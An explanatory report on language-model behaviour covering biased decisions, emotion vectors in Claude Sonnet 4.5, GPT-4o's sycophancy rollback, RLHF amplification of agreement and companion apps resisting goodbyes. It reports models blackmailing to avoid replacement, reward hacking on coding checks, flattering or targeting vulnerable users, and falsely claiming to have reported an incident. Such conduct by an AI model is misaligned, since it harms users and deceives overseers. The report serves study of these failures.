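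The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, if someone is on an important call when their roommate needs help, a model might contradict itself by saying no both to leaving the call and to staying on it. In a study based on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, rewording the question this way made a difference of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. The models exaggerated omission bias, which people also have, but the preference for "no" was largely specific to the models.

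To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that had only learned to predict text showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. The version that Meta had trained to be a chatbot showed both. This suggests that the biases came from the later training on human ratings. Raters who see one question at a time can't notice that the model would also say no to the opposite question. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and other developers' training may have different effects.

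Prejudice between groups seems to arise earlier, when models learn to predict text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models trained only to predict text favoured their own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the further-trained models did. Chatbot training can therefore reduce one bias while it creates another, so developers need to test the finished model as well as its training data.

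According to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), the order of the options in a moral dilemma, or labels such as "A" and "B", can influence a model's choice. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a model with fewer biases is not always a better adviser. Such a model may be repeating the correct answer to a famous psychology puzzle from its training text.

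### Two different requirements

A tester can check one answer at a time whether a model meets the requirement "The model must not express prejudice", and GPT-4 would have met it. Testing for prejudice in a model's decisions requires looking for a pattern across many answers, since each may look reasonable on its own. On the hiring task, GPT-4 gave the Black candidate the lower-status job 84 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's answers through a moderation tool that looks for hate, harassment and similar content, and it flagged almost none of them. This kind of filter checks only what a model expresses, so it can't test whether its decisions are prejudiced.

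To check the second, a tester can submit the same pair of candidates many times, swap only the names, and count who gets which job. The requirement should limit bias in both directions, because models do not always favour the majority. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) studied 50,400 answers to ethical dilemmas from nine models and found biases in every model, but the groups that benefited varied with the model and the scenario. The requirement should also name the model version, the prompts and the reasoning setting, since Claude Opus 4.1 scored three times as high on the word test with reasoning off as with it on. A similar requirement for advice would be that reversing a question must reverse the answer.

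A model that passes an association test before release can still become biased if it makes decisions and learns from the results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that language models can develop social biases they did not inherit from their training data. For example, a model whose first few hires from one group happened to do well might keep choosing from that group and never find out how good the others were. A test before release could not find a bias that does not exist yet, so the developer would have to keep counting the model's decisions by group while the system is in use.

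## Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Bai and colleagues judged models by counting their answers, partly because many companies keep their models' internals private. Anthropic has full access to its own models, and in its April 2026 study, Nicholas Sofroniew, Isaac Kauvar and their colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals for patterns that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. They then strengthened or weakened these patterns and measured how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail.

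According to the researchers, the model picks up emotional patterns by learning to predict human text, and the assistant falls back on them in situations its developers' instructions don't cover. A task that would make a person desperate could therefore make the assistant act desperately, although no developer intended it.

### How to build an emotion vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises them in a series of stages called layers. An emotion vector is a direction in this space of numbers. The recipe for finding one is mostly averaging:

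1. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. That makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations and dialogue.
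3. The model read the stories back. The researchers averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the fences largely cancel out.
5. They had the model read deliberately unemotional dialogues and found the main directions in which its activations varied there, enough to account for half the variance. They removed these directions from every emotion vector.

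If m_e is the average for emotion e, m is the average across emotions, and p₁ to p_K are the directions from the neutral dialogues, each of length 1, the vector is

v_e = (m_e − m) − Σ_k [(m_e − m) · p_k] p_k

To read a vector, the researchers measure how closely the activations at a given token point in its direction. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt:

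h′ = h + s N v_e / ‖v_e‖

Here h is the original activation, N is the typical length of activations at that layer, and s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5 percent as long as a typical activation, and a negative strength reverses the vector's direction.

### What the vectors respond to

The researchers tested the vectors on a large collection of documents and confirmed that each activated strongly on passages illustrating its emotion. In behavioural tests, activation of the "angry" vector rose while the model processed a request to increase gambling-style spending among young, low-income players.

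Passages like these contain many emotional words, so the researchers also wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In a related prompt, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the overdose. The user in that prompt isn't frightened, so the vector was tracking the danger of the situation.

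The painkiller test is important because much simpler methods can sort the stories. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each story by the average of its words' embeddings, which ignores word order and context. On stories that another model wrote from Anthropic's prompt, this method picked the right emotion out of 12 between 41 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest is easy to classify as desperate from its vocabulary alone. But averaging embeddings can't be used to test the painkiller prompts or the effects of steering, which Barenholtz considers the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

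### Preferences between activities

If the vectors affect the model's choices, they should predict which tasks it prefers. The researchers wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions.

They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. An activity gains points when it is chosen over another, and gains more if the other has a high score. On the usual chess scale, a player rated d points above another should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

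Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). One exception was boring work, which activated "blissful" more than most activities did but ranked well below average.

Next, the researchers steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the chess scale, an activity evenly matched with another would then win 77 percent of their contests with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the ones that best predicted preferences also tended to change them most (a correlation of 0.85).

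The vectors clearly influence choices, but the size of these effects is hard to interpret because the steering was very strong, at 0.5. When the researchers steered the model towards "blissful" and asked it to describe the fraud, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at a strength of 0.3, and at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud at all. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model misreading the options.

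### Misconduct under pressure

The experiments on misconduct used much weaker pushes of at most 0.1. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and reads emails showing that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge has a secret he badly wants to keep. The researchers counted how often the model used the secret to blackmail him. They tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone in this scenario.

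In another test, the model must write a program that passes a set of checks, but no honest solution can pass them. The model can admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that works only on the examples in the checks. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on one coding task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
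| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with a strong push away from "desperate" to about 70 percent with an equally strong push towards it. For "calm", the same change lowered the rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

Among other emotions, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which does not fit the idea that any push would disrupt the model and make it misbehave. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's written reasoning then contained fewer moral reservations. Anger increased blackmail only up to a point. With a stronger push, the model exposed the secret to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten with. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities,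 and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests this more formally in models that also process pictures. Random pushes of the same size had small effects and, unlike the emotion vectors, did not favour one emotion over the others.

Steering shows that a vector can cause misconduct, but not how much the vector contributes when nobody is steering the model. Anthropic has weaker evidence on that question. It ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the versions that produced more blackmail tended to activate "desperate" more and "calm" less. Anthropic also notes that emotion vectors are only one of many influences on such behaviour.

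The model sometimes misbehaved without visible emotion. Steering away from "calm" filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in the coding example the reasoning stayed orderly, and a reviewer checking the text for signs of distress would have found none.

### Flattery and harshness

Emotion vectors also affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which partly results from training on people's approval. Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

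In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed that the user test the idea by painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition and called the paintings a gift. When steered away from "calm" at the same strength, it swore, told the user they were having a mental breakdown and demanded that they see a psychiatrist at once.

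Calm therefore reduces cheating but increases sycophancy, so a developer who turned it up could get a model that agrees with delusions. Anthropic suggests aiming for the honest but warm disagreement of a trusted adviser, and perhaps finding a way to separate sycophancy from emotion altogether.

### What later training changed

If the patterns come from human text, they should exist before a model learns to be an assistant. The researchers compared the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the version that had only learned to predict text. They used the same vectors for both, assuming the vectors had kept their meaning. Just before the reply, the two versions' emotion readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Much of the pattern was therefore present before the model learned to be an assistant.

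Later training mainly changed the model's tone. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less so. These changes were almost the same on neutral and difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90), which suggests a general shift rather than lessons about particular situations. When a user called the model basically perfect, the earlier version said it was flattered, but the finished one said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The two versions preferred similar activities, but the finished model rejected harmful ones more consistently.

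Other researchers have found similar patterns in other models. In Claude, the 171 vectors differ mainly in valence, or how pleasant the emotion is, and next in roughly arousal, or how intense it is. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the vectors' positions correlated with the ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with no assistant training, and found a correlation of 0.72 for valence. The arousal result was similar to Claude's but held only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

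Claude wrote the stories in both of these studies, so Gemma was processing emotions as Claude portrays them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used stories by two small open models instead, and its best correlations for valence were 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. Neither replication included steering, so there is more independent support for the structure of the vectors than for their effects on misconduct.

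### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4's emotional behaviour without examining its internals. They gave it the 20 items of a standard anxiety questionnaire, such as "I am tense", each with a four-point scale, so total scores can range from 20 to 80.

GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average, which would indicate little or no anxiety in a person. When the researchers put a first-person account of a traumatic event, such as a road accident or an ambush, before every item, the average rose to 67.8, well into the range for high anxiety. Adding a relaxation exercise after the account lowered it to 44.4. Neutral text raised the score less than any traumatic account and lowered it less than any relaxation exercise. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor and do not suggest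 that GPT-4 experiences emotions as people do.

These scores are weaker evidence than the steering results. The traumatic account was part of every prompt, so GPT-4 may have answered as the narrator would. A model trained to predict text should do this whether or not anything like anxiety affects its other behaviour. The experiment also measured only GPT-4's self-reports. In the steering experiments, the researchers kept the prompt the same, changed only the activations, and measured whether the model cheated or made a threat.

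Self-reports can also miss a change caused by steering. When Anthropic steered Claude towards "angry" and had it complete "I feel", Claude wrote that it was functioning properly, with its systems running. Steering did make emotion words more likely on average, but a questionnaire could easily have shown nothing unusual.

Questionnaires still have a practical advantage, since anyone who can prompt the model can use one. But Ben-Zion and colleagues were interested in anxiety partly because earlier research had found that anxiety-inducing prompts made a chatbot's biases worse. Testing for those biases directly, before and after the traumatic text, would be more useful than an anxiety score.

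### Whether these are emotions

Anthropic uses the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that is modelled on how people act under an emotion and driven by an internal representation of that emotion. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence more narrowly, as being about "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

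The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even calling Claude's emotions "functional" goes too far. Human emotions help people interpret a situation and then reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. Claude's representations do some of this interpreting, but brain studies find that the same human emotion produces different patterns in different people and on different occasions. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think a consistent vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what fear means than like fear itself. They also see no reorganisation, because the network goes through the same sequence of computations whichever vector is active.

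Anthropic replies to the related charge that this is "just" role-play by pointing out that the model does all its work by playing the assistant. If the character's desperation leads to cheating, the user gets bad code whether or not the desperation is role-played. Goldenberg and Gross would answer that anything in the context can change a model's output, and that changing the output isn't enough to make something an emotion. But their second objection can be tested. Although the sequence of computations is fixed, the model can draw more heavily on some earlier words than others. Researchers could measure whether steering it towards fear makes it concentrate on fewer words, or on threatening ones.

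Another objection is that the vectors do not persist as a mood does. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words. When Claude writes a story about a frightened character, for example, they represent the character's fear. The researchers tried to build a detector for lasting emotional states. In dialogues written for the purpose, it identified the hidden emotion from 15 options 76 percent of the time. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so they did not trust it.

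They reply that persistence may be the wrong test for this kind of network. The network can draw on any earlier part of the conversation, so it could reactivate the same emotion whenever it becomes relevant. They also accept that a lasting state might exist in a form their methods missed.

Another concern is that Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors may partly capture its storytelling habits. The researchers tried to reduce such effects by removing the directions found in neutral text. They also steered the model and asked it what had just happened, and it replied that it had no context rather than inventing events from the stories. Vectors derived from dialogues gave similar results.

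The researchers concede that some distortion probably remains, and van der Ben and colleagues found evidence of it. In both their models, the correlation with human ratings of arousal rose above 0.4 with one set of stories but never exceeded 0.21 with the other. This casts more doubt on the vectors' names than on their effects, because adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often even if that label is a poor one.

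### What a requirement could measure

No tester can check whether a model feels desperate, so a requirement should limit how much emotional pressure changes the model's behaviour. For example, a tester could present the same impossible coding task twice, once in neutral wording and once after several failures with a deadline approaching. The requirement might be for the model to say that the task is impossible in at least 99 percent of runs under both conditions. The tasks would have to look like ordinary work, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Any limit on sycophancy needs a matching limit on harshness, or a developer could reduce sycophancy by making the model unkind.

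Requiring the model to always sound calm could do harm, even though it would be easy to check. Anthropic warns that training a model not to show emotion may teach it to conceal the underlying state, and that this could lead to other kinds of deception. The researchers also found separate vectors for emotions that a situation implies but the speaker does not express. When users complained about the assistant, it answered calmly, and the vector for unexpressed anger became more active while the ordinary "angry" vector did not.

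A developer could also monitor the vectors directly. An awareness requirement might be that the system must alert a reviewer whenever the "desperate" vector passes a set level during the assistant's own turn. The alert would need to be limited to that turn because, in the blackmail test, the vector also rose while the model was reading the executive's panicked email. Even then there would be false alarms. In one long coding session, the vector rose when the assistant merely noticed how much of its token budget it had used.

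A single spike in an emotion vector's activation is a poor trigger for an alarm. Hollowell found that at least 52 percent of Gemma's vectors peaked on structural pieces of text instead of meaningful words. Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. An average over a whole passage should be more reliable, but the developer would still have to measure how many bad runs the alarm catches and how often it interrupts harmless work. Businesses that use a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so they would need the developer to run this monitor for them. They could check only the model's behaviour themselves.

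## A chatbot trained to please its users

Anthropic's researchers made Claude more sycophantic by steering it towards emotions such as "loving". In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic by changing the rewards it used in training. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

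In the last stage of GPT-4o's training, OpenAI combined several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effects of the individual changes.

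The update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, and released it because users in the trial had responded well.

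The trial was weak evidence because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn model had flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT wrote them.

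OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels when the user reads it, but advice that feels good then can turn out badly.

### How training magnifies a small preference

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and developers usually fit the scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

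P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when raters lean towards agreement.

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55 times in 100. To match their choices, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The chatbot's training then raises its expected reward while limiting how far it moves from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

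old probability × e^(βr)

where β is the strength of the training. The odds of agreeing are therefore multiplied by e^(0.20β). If the chatbot originally agreed with the mistake 30 percent of the time, the results are:

| Training strength β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 20 | 55 | 96% |

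In every row, the raters prefer agreement 55 percent of the time. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, training at a strength of 10 would have cut agreement from 30 percent to about 5 percent. Optimisation magnifies a small preference in either direction, so it matters a great deal which answer the raters slightly favour.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing answers above correcting ones. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply, and had the reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest.

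One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would keep agreement at 30 percent. Shapira and colleagues proved that such a correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test it. The correction needs a detector that recognises agreement even when the answer only implies it, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

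### Whether raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked more closely at three large collections of human choices and found a weaker pattern. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about morals or relationships. It gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

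| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, which weakens the claim that people teach chatbots to flatter because they always enjoy flattery. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, and the worked example shows that even a small preference for agreement can grow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train chatbots on the three collections, so they could not measure how much each would have increased sycophancy.

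Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because any mistaken belief in the question is their own. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this conjecture, but the two collections also differ in their instructions and subjects.

Hiring more raters won't necessarily help. Developers often check quality by looking for raters who disagree with the others, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that this check cannot remove a bias the raters share.

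An AI judge can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with 20 such guides agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for versions trained with guides that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, even though the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it.

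### When only a few users reward bad advice

In the examples so far, the chatbot treats all users alike. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model could learn to single out the users who reward harmful answers. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their conversations. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the Llama model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

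| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky act | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

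At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, and gave them background descriptions implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model still learned to detect them and encourage them in harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

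The safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

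Published tests of sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training, and the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as before. Williams and colleagues had more success using another model to review conversations like those used in training. The reviewing model recognised open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and simulated users whose ratings would reward it, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens in real products. The 2 percent result is still worrying, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who reward advice that harms them.

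### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

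Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. In letters to the other person, half of those who read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who read critical advice.

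Participants rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the same adviser again. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings would therefore reward the advice that made participants less willing to apologise. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral answers, but readers often took them as approval. In the live experiment, nobody could check who had really been at fault, and a chatbot that endorses someone who behaved well is not being sycophantic. This is less of a problem for the forum conflicts, which forum readers had already judged.

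### Reinforcement over long conversations

Agreement may do more harm when it accumulates. A chatbot that affirms a mistaken belief can make the user more confident, so the user states the belief more strongly in the next message. That message becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to, which makes further agreement more likely. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares this loop to the psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

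Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 workplace conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing users with different levels of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the simulation is better evidence about how chatbots adapt to users than about how users respond. The researchers say that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common this feedback loop is. Some people report benefits from confiding in chatbots, including fewer suicidal thoughts.

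Allan Brooks spent nearly a month talking to ChatGPT, which told him that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT said it had alerted OpenAI's staff, which it had no ability to do. This happened in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update, so restoring the older version had not solved the problem.

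### Warmth and accuracy

Companies want chatbots to sound friendly, but training them to be friendly can make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten answers and tested them on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

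The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on plain questions, 11.9 points higher when the user said they were sad, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Retraining itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage. On standard tests, all five warm models did about as well as before in mathematics, and four did in general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI did with its offline tests.

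The reason warmth has this effect is uncertain. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on their writing may learn that kindness and agreement go together. Commercial developers use more elaborate training than Ibrahim and colleagues did, and may avoid some of the loss.

Users have good reasons to want warmth, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with them. In one of Cheng's experiments, some answers were warm and humanlike while others were neutral and machinelike. The tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the endorsement, so a chatbot should be able to disagree kindly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they don't know whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

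### When agreement is right, and how models score

Chatbots should often agree with their users, because people are often right and someone who describes a bereavement may need sympathy more than analysis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses or fails to challenge something that needs correcting. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, recorded whether each claim deserved agreement, and had another model grade the answers. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92 percent of a sample.

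Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI agreed inappropriately at rates ranging from 0.18 to 47.88 percent. They included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, though companies have since released newer models. This range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce sycophancy. The rates overstate how often it happens in ordinary use, because the test messages were meant to provoke it. Scores also depend heavily on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with wrong beliefs 64 percent of the time on average.

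Models gave in most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34 percent, compared with 14 percent for the most open-minded users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the overall rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

This complicates one of OpenAI's proposed remedies. OpenAI argued that no single personality could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Letting users choose a tone may be harmless, but a system that also remembers their opinions has more opportunities to agree with them.

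### The missing release requirement

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it, so a sycophantic model could pass every check. The missing requirement was a limit on sycophancy, measured before each release, that could stop the release.

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about the update could have been enough to stop it.

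Neither account gives a limit for acceptable sycophancy. A testable requirement might be that a model endorses no more than 2 percent of the false claims in a fixed test set and disputes no more than 2 percent of the true ones. The test set should include sad users, stored user profiles and long conversations, because a model that corrects a false claim in a plain question may still endorse it under those conditions.

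The developer should also report results separately for users who seem dependent or easily led. If these users account for 2 percent of the test conversations, a model could give every one of them a harmful answer and raise the overall rate of harmful answers by only 2 percentage points.

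## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Hundreds of millions of people use companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases, so they usually gain when a conversation continues. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of such apps, reports that every app it covered disclosed the charge for a feature only after the user had started to engage with the feature.

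When a user wants to leave, their interest differs from the company's. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half. Unlike closing a website, saying goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user has gone.

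### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers used GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each of six apps, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

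| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
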